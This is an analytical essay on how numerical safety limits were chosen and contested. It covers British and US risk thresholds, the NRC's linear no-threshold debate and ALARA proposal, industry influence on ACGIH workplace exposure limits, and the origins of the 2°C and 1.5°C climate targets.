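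These are yearly risks, while the American 1 in a million covers a lifetime. A risk of 1 in a million every year for 70 years adds up to about 1 in 14,000, so the level HSE finds broadly acceptable is 70 times the FDA's "essentially zero". A worker who faced the British ceiling risk throughout a 40-year career would have about a 4% chance of being killed.

The upper limits would look alarmingly lax on their own. Most of the protection comes from the duty to keep reducing risk, so exactly where HSE put the boundaries matters less. But "reasonably practicable" is vague, so a company and an inspector can disagree about when to stop reducing risk. New Jersey used a similar three-part scheme for waste incinerators, according to Kelly. It treated cancer risks below one in a million as negligible, ruled out those above one in 10,000 and judged the rest case by case.

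The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and other civilian uses of radioactive material, based its benchmark on everyday dangers. Under the safety goals it adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. About 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so the first goal came to roughly 1 in 2 million a year. The cancer goal came to about 1 in 500,000 a year.

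Comparing the risks with everyday dangers justifies the numbers in a way the public can understand, though someone still had to choose 0.1% rather than 1%. Oddly, the goals, taken literally, would also allow more risk from reactors if more people died in car crashes. The NRC uses the goals to judge whether its regulations are strict enough, not as legal limits for each plant. Compliance also depends on calculated accident probabilities, which, as Weinberg pointed out, nobody can check by watching reactors.

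### The dispute over the straight line

The NRC limits radiation workers to 5 rem a year and members of the public to 0.1 rem a year from a licensed facility. A rem is a unit of dose that accounts for the biological effects of different kinds of radiation. By a common estimate, each rem adds about 1 in 2,000 to a person's chance of dying of cancer. This estimate comes largely from people who received much higher doses, especially atomic bomb survivors.

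Among those survivors, cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, the effect becomes very hard to detect. Suppose 100,000 people each receive 1 rem. The linear model predicts 50 extra cancer deaths, but about 20,000 of these people would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone typically moves that total by more than 100 in either direction. Differences in smoking and diet add more noise.

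Defenders of the model therefore rely partly on biology. For a threshold to exist, cells would have to repair all the damage from low doses, or a single track of radiation through a cell would have to be harmless. NRC staff judged in 2012 that this was unlikely, because the body's defences against tumours are efficient but not perfect. A 2020 review of people exposed to 10 rem or less concluded that any threshold for cancer is no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of what an American worker is allowed to receive in a year. There is also growing evidence that the threshold for radiation-induced cataracts is lower than specialists long believed, or that there is none.

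Critics reply that extrapolating risk from high doses ignores cell responses at low doses, such as DNA repair and adaptation to stress. At very low doses, the uncertainty range for the estimated risk includes zero. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, warned in 1977 that the true risk at low doses might be lower than its deliberately cautious assumption implied.

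Some critics go further and argue that a little radiation is good for people, an idea called hormesis. In three petitions in 2015, critics asked the NRC to abandon the linear model, double the workers' limit to 10 rem, and raise the public's limit a hundredfold to the same level. The NRC refused in 2021 because it saw no compelling evidence for hormesis, and no authoritative scientific body supported using it to set limits.

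The critics are right that studies of exposed people have not demonstrated harm at a tenth of a rem. But those studies are too noisy to distinguish 50 deaths from none, so the lack of a visible effect does little to support a threshold. The critics' complaint about cost is more persuasive, but it concerns how much risk to tolerate rather than the shape of the curve. It also depends on an estimate of the risk per rem, because without one nobody could say whether a precaution was worth the money. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the NRC gives $5,200 as an example of a reasonable price for sparing one person one rem. At 1 death per 2,000 rem, that is about $10 million for each death avoided.

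### What the US regulator has done since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the NRC to reconsider the linear model and the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which works much like the British duty. The order also told the NRC to consider "determinate radiation limits", under which operators would not have to reduce doses that were already below a fixed number.

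In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep the linear model because no alternative both had enough scientific support and was ready for use in regulation. It also declined to set fixed safe doses for cancer, saying the evidence did not support them. The ordinary dose limits would stay the same, and the main change would be to remove ALARA. The NRC argues that people had begun to make any available reduction without asking whether it was reasonable, and that companies often spend far more per rem avoided than its own guidance suggests. It would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", under which operators must take progressively stricter measures as doses reach set levels below the limits.

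The proposal would also let workers exceed some annual limits if their total over several years stayed within bounds, and let operators apply for higher public limits case by case. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh as saying, "We're just removing the ambiguity."

How much ALARA matters depends on how much risk the limits alone permit. At 1 in 2,000 per rem, a worker who received the full 5 rem would run a risk of about 1 in 400 from each year's exposure, well above the British ceiling of 1 in 1,000. The international commission recommends limiting workers to an average of 2 rem a year, which carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, but the NRC decided in 1991 not to adopt that limit. A member of the public who received 0.1 rem every year for 70 years would have a lifetime risk of about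 1 in 290, some 3,500 times the well-known one-in-a-million level. Most people receive far less than the limits, partly because of ALARA.

The NRC expects its remaining rules and the industry's habits to keep doses low. That is plausible for existing plants, whose operators could continue their current programmes. It is less certain for companies building new kinds of reactor. They have no such habits yet, and Nieh hopes the new rules will let them move faster.

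The NRC estimates the savings at only about $9.5 million a year for the entire industry. That is hard to reconcile with its statement that excessive caution has sometimes come at great economic cost or stifled innovation. However, its analysis leaves out some benefits that it could not quantify, and quicker development of new reactors might be worth much more.

The Union of Concerned Scientists said in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that the NRC "bent to political pressure". McGuire reports that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes new reactors, supported keeping the linear model but had concerns about other parts of the proposal. *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) describes a wider dispute about the NRC's independence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said Trump's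 orders had compromised that independence, partly by requiring the NRC to submit regulatory changes to the White House for approval. Nieh rejected this and said the NRC still makes its own decisions.

The proposal gives both sides some support. The NRC did not propose fixed safe doses, as an agency that simply did what the president wanted probably would have. But when it refused the petitions in 2021, it defended ALARA as requiring only reasonable measures, and it says this is still true. It bases the change mainly on its experience of how operators and inspectors apply the rule, not on new evidence that low doses are harmless. The NRC has proposed the change openly and invited objections, so it would not count as drift, but it would alter how much risk the system tolerates while the headline limits stay the same.

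In March 2026 NRC officials still expected to meet the order's 23 November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). A later timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) puts the final radiation rule at 17 February 2027. The Department of Energy, which oversees its own reactors separately, has already dropped ALARA.

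## How industry shaped workplace exposure limits

Because the Supreme Court had insisted on evidence of a significant risk, OSHA estimated how many deaths a stricter benzene limit would prevent. Most American workplace limits never went through such a calculation. OSHA took them in 1971 from a list that a private association, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), had published as guidance. Chemical companies supplied some of the evidence behind that list, and from 1970 their employees drafted many of its entries.

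### From a private list to the law

Despite its name, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) has no formal ties to the US government. According to *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988), its first members were federal, state and local officials, but academics and industry consultants joined within a few years. Since 1946, a committee of volunteers has published limits for chemicals in workplace air. These limits are now called Threshold Limit Values (TLVs), and most are averages over a working day.

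Herbert Stokinger, a government toxicologist who chaired the committee for many years, recalled in a 1971 talk that his predecessor at the Public Health Service had preferred "threshold limits" to the older term "maximal allowable concentrations". The newer term suggests that each chemical has a natural threshold, although the committee had acknowledged by 1948 that its limits balanced health against the cost to industry.

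The law that created OSHA let the agency adopt existing standards without public hearings during its first two years. OSHA issued about 425 limits this way, according to a later court ruling, *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (available on Justia). Most came from rules for government contractors, which repeated ACGIH's 1968 list.

West Germany had already adopted the TLVs in 1955, and they strongly influenced limits in Britain, Japan and much of western Europe. ILO Encyclopaedia's *Occupational Exposure Limits* (2011) describes the TLVs as the most widely accepted limits in the United States and most other countries. When German experts later reviewed 150 of their own limits, and then 300 more, they found that fewer than 10% had enough support from animal tests or field experience.

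### Evidence that only companies had

The committee had little data. No federal agency regulated hazards in general industry until 1971, and university researchers depended on companies for money and access to factories. Companies knew the most about what their workers breathed and how often they fell ill, but were not obliged to share this information. In 1969 Stokinger called the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances "pathetic". At that time, the committee had set about a quarter of the TLVs by analogy, assuming that a chemical would behave like others with a similar structure.

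Castleman and Ziem investigated how much the committee relied on what companies told it privately. They read the entry for every chemical in the 1986 *Documentation*, the book in which ACGIH explains each limit, and looked for unpublished company communications, such as letters and reports. They then judged from the text whether this material had been important in setting the limit or in deciding whether the chemical caused cancer. They found that it had been important for 89 substances and was the only basis given for another 15. Together these 104 made up more than a sixth of the list. The counts depend on judgment, and Castleman and Ziem expected other experts to arrive at slightly different ones.

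Most of the documents were unobtainable. New Jersey's health department asked 17 companies for theirs, and nine sent old material or commented on their work. Stokinger admitted that some of the information had come by telephone and that nobody had written it down.

The surviving evidence was often thin. The entry for zinc stearate, a powder used in making rubber, cited a manufacturer's observation that workers had breathed the dust for many years without ill effects. The company later said that nobody had done an organised study of those workers. For an iron compound, the *Documentation* reported that a DuPont experiment on six rats "caused no fatalities". DuPont's report showed that the testicles of all six had wasted away, though Castleman and Ziem could not establish whether the company had told the committee this.

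In April 1968 the committee decided to raise its limit for tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, from 0.075 to 0.10 milligrams per cubic metre. The day before the meeting, a DuPont employee had reported that workers exposed to more than the old limit had near-normal levels of lead in their urine. Yet in October 1967 Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's foremost medical expert, had written to Stokinger that he "would not take the risk" of exposing workers to even the old limit. Kehoe wanted ACGIH to withdraw the limit quietly because he expected somebody to treat it as authoritative.

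### Company scientists on the committee

A toxicologist from Dow Chemical joined the committee's work in 1970, and an industrial hygienist from DuPont followed in 1972. ACGIH listed such people as consultants and said they did not officially vote, but they drafted the case for particular limits, often for their own employers' products. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, found from committee minutes and other records that the committee had assigned more than 40 Dow products to one Dow toxicologist, Theodore Torkelson. Two DuPont employees had handled 20 of their company's products.

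ACGIH replied that the full committee approved every limit. But a typical meeting covered 20 to 30 substances, and the members were unpaid and had their own drafts to prepare. They never received all the supporting studies in advance, so they would have had trouble noticing what a draft left out.

The limit for vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, shows how this worked. In 1961 Torkelson had published animal tests that found effects at 100 parts per million, and he had recommended a limit of 50. The committee proposed cutting its limit from 500 to 50. In 1966 Stokinger met 50 company representatives in Pittsburgh, who told him that a limit of 50 might be too low. Torkelson suggested waiting for more experience, so the committee put off the change. In 1971 it set the limit at 200.

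In 1974 the public learned that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer, and that the gas caused similar tumours in animals at 50 parts per million (ppm). OSHA cut the legal limit to 1 ppm that year. The industry complied and soon started growing again. In 1977 the committee, where Torkelson was still responsible for the chemical, adopted a limit of 5 ppm.

When Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official, retired from the committee in 1975, he complained to Stokinger that in many cases the industry representatives recommended limits "much above the action levels used in their own plants". A high TLV could benefit a company. Regulators used TLVs as a reference point, so a high one tended to reduce the cost of regulation. It also helped in court, where a manufacturer could argue that it had thought exposures below the TLV were safe. In 1935, before ACGIH existed, a group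 of industrialists facing huge claims for lung disease had already planned dust standards that would "act as a defense against personal injury suits".

### The asbestos limit

ACGIH's limit for asbestos was 5 million dust particles per cubic foot of air from 1946 to 1970. It came from a 1938 survey by the Public Health Service, which had called the number tentative. Workers who breathed more than that clearly developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. But the Service also found early to moderate asbestosis in people whose total exposure equaled less than ten years at the limit.

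The limit does not seem to have taken cancer into account. In 1949 the British government reported that 31 of 235 people who had died with asbestosis also had cancer of the lung or its lining. By 1964 there was evidence that nearly half of asbestos insulation workers were dying of cancer or asbestosis caused by their work, after average exposures of about the same order as the limit. Speakers from government and industry criticised the limit at a conference in New York that year.

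Several committee members had asbestos companies as clients. Arthur Vorwald, a member from 1951 to 1956, assessed compensation claims for companies and ran a confidential animal study that appears to have confirmed that asbestos causes cancer. He never discussed the study in his publications. Paul Gross, who chaired the subcommittee on dusts, did research for Johns-Manville, a leading manufacturer. In 1968 the committee circulated a draft stating that no safe limit could be established for crocidolite, or blue asbestos, and that workers exposed to it should wear helmets with their own air supply. The committee invited comments mainly from people connected with industry, and dropped the proposal before publishing that year's list.

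Castleman and Ziem do not show who persuaded the committee to drop it, or that members with asbestos clients blocked a stricter limit. ACGIH's delay is easier to establish. It could change its limits every year without holding hearings, yet it adopted a new asbestos limit in 1974, two years after OSHA did. It tightened the limit for the most common type of asbestos in 1980, four years after the United States government and eleven years after Britain's.

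### Safe levels or achievable ones

ACGIH defined a TLV as a level to which "nearly all workers may be repeatedly exposed day after day without adverse effect". Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, checked this definition against the published human studies that the committee had cited. They kept the studies that clearly stated the exposure, the number of people exposed and the number affected. The median group had about ten people.

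They compared the proportion of people affected with their exposure as a multiple of the limit. If the limits marked where harm begins, that proportion should have risen as exposure rose further above the limit. They also compared the limits with the exposures that the studies happened to report. The table gives r², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for.

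| | 1976 list | 1986 list |
|---|---|---|
| Substances with usable data | 70 | 29 |
| Groups of people | 158 | 72 |
| People affected at or below the limit | 17% | 14% |
| r², exposure relative to the limit and proportion affected | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| r², limit and exposure reported in the studies | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The limits correlated much more closely with the exposures in the studies than with harm. A typical TLV was between half and twice the average reported exposure. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had probably set many limits at levels it thought industry could achieve.

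Stokinger had said something similar in 1968, when he wrote that long industrial experience produced "realistic" limits, without the large safety factors that led to "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes". In *Current Problems of Setting Occupational Exposure Standards*, he wrote that for substances such as beryllium and quartz, the committee took the action "mutually agreed upon by industry" and ACGIH. The committee had also raised the limit for lead dust and fumes in 1957, and in later explanations it mentioned that many industries had found the lower limit difficult to achieve.

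The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Researchers tend to find potent chemicals at low concentrations and mild ones at high concentrations, so even a committee that cared only about health would set limits that roughly followed the exposures in its sources. For the 1986 list, Roach and Rappaport looked only for studies that seemed to include exposures at or below the limit, which could have strengthened the correlation. The percentages also depend on a few large groups. Leaving out 1,182 workers who handled the explosive tetryl raises the 17% figure to 27%.

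A more convincing part of the paper compares the committee's reasons for its limits on 28 substances with the original studies. For 21 of the substances, researchers had already reported adverse effects below the limit. The committee recommended a ceiling of 50 parts per million for butyl alcohol, a solvent, although 25 parts per million had irritated the eyes, nose and throat of most of ten volunteers. Many of the effects were similarly mild, but some were more serious. Seven of 14 workers exposed to a PCB, an industrial oil, at a tenth of its limit had developed chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease.

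In 1988 OSHA proposed to update its limits, mostly by adopting the current TLVs. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research institute that advises OSHA, submitted evidence that the limits for 98 substances were too lax. NIOSH had numerical recommendations for 50 of these. *Implications of OSHA's Reliance on TLVs in Developing the Air Contaminants Standard* (Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport, 1991) compared them with the limits OSHA later adopted. The median legal limit was 2.5 times NIOSH's figure, and seven legal limits were at least 100 times NIOSH's. The largest gap was a factor of 1,000, for substances including the PCB that had caused chloracne.

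NIOSH had picked out the substances it thought workers were poorly protected from, so these ratios do not describe the whole list. They do show that OSHA had stricter advice available from a government body. NIOSH also warned that some of its own recommendations were out of date and not strict enough.

### How well the committee's defence holds up

In 1988 Stokinger defended the TLVs by saying that there had been no serious health effects at or below them in more than 40 years. The asbestos record makes that very hard to believe, and benzene also counts against it. The 1986 *Documentation* cited an unpublished Dow study as showing no excess deaths, but by then Dow's researchers had counted four deaths from one type of leukaemia in the same workforce, where they would have expected 0.9. An OSHA scientist put those workers' average exposure at 5.5 parts per million, when the TLV was 10. Four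 deaths is a small number, but they occurred in a workforce the committee had cited as evidence of safety.

Roach and Rappaport asked why the committee had kept lowering its limits if they had always been safe. It had cut the limit for benzene from 100 to 10 parts per million, and for vinyl chloride from 500 to 5. These reductions could reasonably be defended as a willingness to learn, since any committee working with poor data will have to revise its numbers. But the committee followed the government in lowering the limits for asbestos and vinyl chloride. It also raised the limit for arsenic fivefold in 1948, the year researchers published strong evidence of lung and skin cancer at a factory making sheep dip.

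The lack of other data is a better defence. The committee could not compel companies to disclose anything, and even in the 1980s its budget was only $30,000 a year, most of which went on travel. If it had refused company data, many chemicals might have had no limit. That justifies listening to companies, but not assigning a chemical to its manufacturer or setting a narrow safety margin. Toxicologists who set food limits often divide by an extra safety factor when studies are missing, whereas Stokinger treated a decade or two of industrial experience as a reason to do without large factors.

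Elkins's reply in 1988 partly supported the critics. Roach and Rappaport report that he hinted at "chicanery" by industry consultants. Other defenders stressed the members' good intentions. Hamilton (1996), in the online post *ACGIH*, quotes an editorial in which the toxicologist Dennis Paustenbach wrote that the early members would now seem like "zealots" for protecting workers. That may well be true of many of them, but a sincere committee can still lose control of its evidence. The case for capture is strong where a manufacturer both supplied unpublished data and drafted the limit. For the rest of the list, the evidence suggests a general leaning towards limits that factories could already meet.

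ACGIH responded to the criticism in part by rewriting the *Documentation*. From 1991 new entries cited only published work, but Castleman and Ziem found that the committee had not reviewed the limits when it revised the references, which made the companies' influence harder to see but did not reduce it. In 1994 the conflict-of-interest policy was still only an understanding that a member who suspected a conflict would discuss it with the chair.

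The committee now has written procedures, set out in ACGIH's *Threshold Limit Values for Chemical Substances Committee (TLV®-CS) Handbook* (2024). ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* warns that the values are not "fine lines between safe and dangerous conditions" or regulatory standards.

### How the American limits froze

By 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 standards for individual substances, and it calculated that reviewing the chemicals then in use one by one would take decades. In January 1989 it tried to cover 428 in a single rule. The rule lowered the limits for 212 substances and set limits for 164 that OSHA had never regulated. About 90% of the final limits were identical to ACGIH's. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths and 55,000 illnesses a year.

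Industry groups sued, as did the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, which thought the limits were too weak. In July 1992 a federal appeals court in Atlanta struck down the entire rule. The judges accepted that OSHA could regulate many substances together and could consult ACGIH, but they required it to support each limit with separate evidence. OSHA had generally not estimated the risk from each substance or explained how it chose its safety factors. It had also been careless about feasibility, judging whether dry cleaners could afford a new solvent limit by comparing their costs with the income of a whole sector that included barbers and funeral homes.

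The AFL-CIO's Margaret Seminario told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning "was not incorrect" but that the outcome was extreme. She thought the unchallenged limits should have stayed in force. Instead, OSHA resumed enforcing the older limits on 22 March 1993, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*.

The ruling perversely protected the 1971 limits, which could not have passed the court's test either, because OSHA had adopted them without hearings or any estimate of risk for each substance. But they were already law, and the test applied only to their replacements. Companies that preferred the old numbers no longer needed to influence a committee, because any general update would now require hundreds of separate justifications. The limits continued to rest on the science of 1968 through drift, since nobody had decided that it was good enough.

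OSHA has replaced some of the old limits one substance at a time. It returned to the general problem in *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) but has not carried out another general update, and many of its limits still date from the 1968 list. Occupational Health & Safety's *Coalition Urges Single Federal Standard for Chemical Safety* (2026) reports that in July 2026 industry groups asked OSHA and the EPA to align their workplace chemical rules and remove duplicates. The effect on workers would depend on which agency's limits were kept.

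States can set stricter limits than OSHA's. In November 2026 a California board proposed a much lower limit for trichloroethylene, a solvent that ACGIH's committee had once assigned to Dow's Torkelson. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE* (2026), the board says the change would cut workers' lifetime cancer risk from 106 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. OSHA uses 1 in 1,000 as a rough guide to a significant risk.

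## How 2°C became the world's climate limit

The reasoning behind the 2°C limit on global warming is public, unlike much of the evidence behind American workplace limits, but it does not form a single argument. An economist mentioned the figure in passing in the 1970s, two groups of experts later reached it in different ways, and European ministers adopted it in 1996. Governments worldwide adopted it in 2010 and added a stricter aim of 1.5°C in 2015.

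### An economist's rough guess

In the 1970s William Nordhaus, an American economist, was building a model to find the cheapest way of limiting carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air, and the model needed a limit. In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?*, Nordhaus (1975) reasoned that the climate should stay well within its normal range of long-term variation. Warming of more than 2 or 3°C above the temperature at the time would take the climate outside anything observed for several hundred thousand years.

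The limit he actually used was a doubling of CO2, which climate models of the time projected would cause between 0.6 and 2.4°C of warming. He called his way of setting it "deeply unsatisfactory" and the results "rough guesses", and he was not even certain he was right about whether CO2 should rise or fall. In his model, this limit required no emissions cuts before the period around 2020.

More than a decade later, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, set up by two UN agencies and an international council of scientists, based its proposed limits on what nature could withstand. Oppenheimer and Petsonk's *Article 2 of the UNFCCC* recounts that the group first proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade, because forests and coastlines adjust slowly. It then added a limit of one or two degrees on total warming.

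The group's report, *Targets and indicators of climatic change*, which Rijsberman and Swart edited for the Stockholm Environment Institute in 1990, explains why there were two figures. Beyond 1°C, warming "may elicit rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses" that could damage ecosystems extensively. But the gases already in the air might make 1°C unavoidable. The group expected the risk of grave damage to increase rapidly beyond the second figure, 2°C. Feasibility was therefore part of the argument by 1990, and politicians later adopted the higher figure. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) concludes from the warning about 1°C that 2°C is not necessarily safe.

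### The German calculation

In 1992 almost every government signed the UN climate convention, which aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but does not define "dangerous". In 1995 the German government's advisory council on global change (WBGU) tried to quantify the term for the first conference of the convention's members. WBGU's *Scenario for the derivation of global CO2-reduction targets and implementation strategies* (1995) worked backwards from tolerable harm to tolerable warming, and then to tolerable emissions.

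WBGU called its first principle "the preservation of creation", a religious term. It estimated that today's ecosystems had developed within a range of global average temperatures from 10.4°C, the coldest of the last ice age, to 16.1°C, the warmest of the warm period before it. It then widened the range by half a degree at each end, to 9.9°C–16.6°C. WBGU put the 1995 average at 15.3°C, which left 1.3°C of further warming before the upper limit.

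According to Pielke's *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, the last step was to add 1.3°C to the warming of about 0.7°C that had already occurred since pre-industrial times, which gives 2°C.

The half degree made the limit looser, whereas a safety margin would have made it stricter. Toxicologists, for example, divide a harmless dose by 100 to set a limit. WBGU instead set its limit half a degree beyond the warmest known conditions, and that choice decided the final number. It wanted to draw the range as generously as possible so that nobody could accuse it of exaggerating the cuts required.

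| Treatment of the half degree | Upper limit | Warming since pre-industrial times |
|---|---|---|
| Added, as WBGU did | 16.6°C | 2.0°C |
| Left out | 16.1°C | 1.5°C |
| Subtracted, as a safety margin | 15.6°C | 1.0°C |

WBGU's second principle was to avoid unreasonable costs. WBGU assumed that society could just about bear losing 5% of world economic output each year to climate damage and adaptation, and noted that West Germany was then transferring about 5% of national output to the East. Most estimates put the cost of a doubling of CO2 at 1 to 2%, but they left out droughts, floods and storms. WBGU therefore judged that warming of 0.2°C per decade might already cost 5%.

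It also assumed that adapting would become harder near the top of the range. Within one degree of the limit, the permitted warming per decade was 0.2°C times the square root of the number of degrees left, so a world a quarter of a degree below the limit could warm by only 0.1°C per decade.

Governments never adopted a limit on the rate of warming, although both groups of experts had proposed one. Human activity has recently been warming the world by about 0.27°C per decade, which is faster than either group's proposed limit.

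WBGU called its work a thought experiment. According to Pielke, *The TW Approach*, a 1999 paper on the method, treated its numbers as provisional. WBGU was also not the only source of the limit. Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011), in *2°C*, found no clear origin for it. Researchers, advisers and officials had been citing the figure at about the same time for different reasons, until it was cited so often that it was hard to avoid.

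### Adoption, and a mismatch in the first version

On 25 June 1996, the European Union's environment ministers agreed in Luxembourg on a position for the next UN climate talks (Hansard, 1996). They declared that average temperatures should not rise more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level, and that CO2 should therefore stay below 550 parts per million, about twice the pre-industrial concentration.

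The ministers' temperature and concentration limits did not match. By 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, equated 2°C with about 450 parts per million of CO2. An American expert committee later put it at about 430, with wide uncertainty, according to Legal Planet's *Climate stabilization targets* (2010). The air now contains nearly that much. If the ministers had made the concentration their main limit, they would have permitted much more warming than they intended.

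The IPCC was also taking numbers from politics. Its 2001 report said earlier studies had used 550 parts per million as a benchmark, perhaps because politicians mentioned it so often. The report presented 2°C as the EU's proposal. The IPCC has never recommended a limit of its own, because governments do not allow it to prescribe policy. Yet in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, political leaders recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C.

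The American government had resisted the 2°C limit and reportedly had it removed from a draft statement for the 2008 G8 summit. At the 2009 Copenhagen conference, governments had hoped to agree on a set of linked commitments, including a date for emissions to peak and cuts by 2050. Cointe and colleagues argue that governments could agree only on 2°C because it was the vaguest option and bound them least directly. The conference took note of the Copenhagen Accord but did not adopt it, and governments formally adopted the limit a year later in Cancún.

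### How 1.5°C got in

Low-lying island states had never accepted 2°C. In 2007 their alliance said at a UN dialogue that this limit was insufficient, and at Copenhagen they campaigned for 1.5°C. The accord did not adopt the lower figure, but it provided for a review by 2015 that would consider it, and the Cancún agreement did the same.

For this review, governments questioned more than 70 experts between 2013 and 2015. The resulting report rejected the idea that warming was safe up to a "guardrail" at 2°C. It instead described 2°C as a defence line and said that less warming would be better. It said the science on 1.5°C was less robust, but still advised pushing the line as low as possible.

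Scientific evidence could not have settled the dispute, because the dispute was largely about whose losses should count. PBL's *Limits to warming* explains that the limit depends on which harm politicians refuse to accept. If they want no significant risk of extra food shortages in any region, for example, the limit has to be below 2°C. A global average also hides the places that fare worst. In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues ask whether the world can simply use an average, "accepting that half will live dangerously". They add that the world had probably already passed any limit that would protect everyone.

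In December 2015 governments agreed in Paris to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. They also asked the IPCC to report on what 1.5°C of warming would mean. Few researchers had studied that level separately, so much of the work came after the decision. The IPCC's 2018 report found that 70 to 90% of warm-water coral reefs would decline at 1.5°C and more than 99% at 2°C. It also found that the sea would rise about 10 centimetres less by 2100 at 1.5°C than at 2°C.

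Evidence that arrives after a decision can still support it. Researchers could have found that the extra half degree of warming hardly mattered, but they found that it mattered a lot. However, they were comparing two numbers that negotiators had chosen, and the same studies would have made 1.4°C look better still. The results therefore show that 1.5°C is better than 2°C, but not that anything special happens at 1.5°C.

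### What the Paris Agreement does not specify

The Paris Agreement does not define "pre-industrial". The IPCC has often measured human influence from 1750, but usable thermometer records start only around 1850, so scientists now generally compare temperatures with the average for 1850 to 1900. The world may have warmed by about 0.1°C before then. At the present rate of warming, counting that 0.1°C would mean reaching the limit roughly four years sooner. Knutti and colleagues note that the choice of baseline is also politically awkward, because it affects how much blame falls on countries that industrialised early.

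The Paris Agreement also does not state an averaging period. Natural variation, such as the warm El Niño phase of the Pacific, can move a single year's temperature by 0.1 or 0.2°C, so one year above 1.5°C does not count as a breach. The IPCC uses 20-year averages. An average centred on this year needs ten more years of measurements, so scientists who waited for it would recognise a breach about a decade late. They can estimate the average sooner by combining past measurements with forecasts, but governments have not agreed on a method.

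The probability of success makes a larger difference. Warming is roughly proportional to all the CO2 that people have ever emitted, so a temperature limit implies a carbon budget, the amount they can still emit before reaching it. The exact relationship is uncertain, and a higher chance of staying below the limit requires a smaller budget. In 2021 the IPCC published these figures, in billions of tonnes of CO2 from the start of 2020:

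| Limit | 50% chance of staying below | 67% chance of staying below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 500 | 400 |
| 2°C | 1,350 | 1,150 |

The world emits about 42 billion tonnes a year, so raising the chance of success from 50% to 67% shrinks the remaining carbon budget by two to five years of emissions. Even at 67%, there is a one-in-three chance of failure. OSHA would be unlikely to approve a plan that gave a factory the same chance of exceeding its benzene limit. Climate negotiators have little room to demand better odds, because they started late and the budget for an 83% chance of staying below 1.5°C would have been only 300 billion tonnes.

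The budget for a given temperature can also change greatly as models improve. In 1995 WBGU calculated that the world could emit just under 1,600 billion more tonnes of carbon, or about 5,900 billion tonnes of CO2, and stay within its temperature range. People emitted roughly 900 billion tonnes of CO2 over the next 25 years, which would have left about 5,000 billion. The IPCC's figure for an even chance of staying below 2°C is little more than a quarter of that remainder. The comparison is rough, because WBGU left out other greenhouse gases and spread the emissions over centuries, giving the oceans more time to absorb them.

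The last gap concerns overshoot, in which warming passes the limit and then falls. Knutti and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments meant the limit as a line never to cross or as a long-term goal they might temporarily exceed. They also thought 1.5°C probably could not be met without overshoot.

Bringing the temperature back down would require removing a great deal of CO2 from the air. By the IPCC's central estimate, each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 adds about 0.45°C, so lowering the temperature by a tenth of a degree would mean removing some 220 billion tonnes, more than five years of current emissions. If warming thaws permafrost and releases more CO2, people would have to remove that as well. Even then, extinct species would not return, and the Greenland ice sheet might regrow only in a climate colder than today's.

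### Is a simple goal worth having if the number is arbitrary?

In 2007 the economist Richard Tol examined the EU's case for 2°C and fairly criticised it for thin arguments, inadequate methods and selective citation. He wanted governments to weigh the costs of cutting emissions against the damage they would prevent. But that calculation would have replaced the judgement behind 2°C with other contestable ones, such as how much future losses matter and what an island lost to rising seas is worth.

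In 2014 the political scientist David Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel called on governments to drop the 2°C goal. They thought it was practically unachievable and said it let politicians pretend to be acting. They also objected to using surface temperature as the measure, because it had risen slowly since 1998 while the oceans went on absorbing heat. They proposed tracking several "vital signs", including ocean heat and CO2 concentration. *Getting Over the 2 Degree Limit on Global Warming* (2014) describes how quickly critics replied, including the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf, and objects that some of them questioned the pair's credentials as well as their argument.

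The critics were right about the measured quantity. The slow period ended soon afterwards with a run of record years. Knutti and colleagues compared the alternatives and still preferred surface temperature, because people have measured it for over a century and it is more clearly linked to harm on land. Reliable records of ocean heat are short, and the deep ocean warms centuries after the surface.

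Victor and Kennel's political complaint has held up better. Knutti and colleagues agreed that the 2°C limit had not produced the necessary emissions cuts. They also said no scientific assessment had ever justified the limit as safe, and described it as a compromise between what seemed possible and what seemed desirable.

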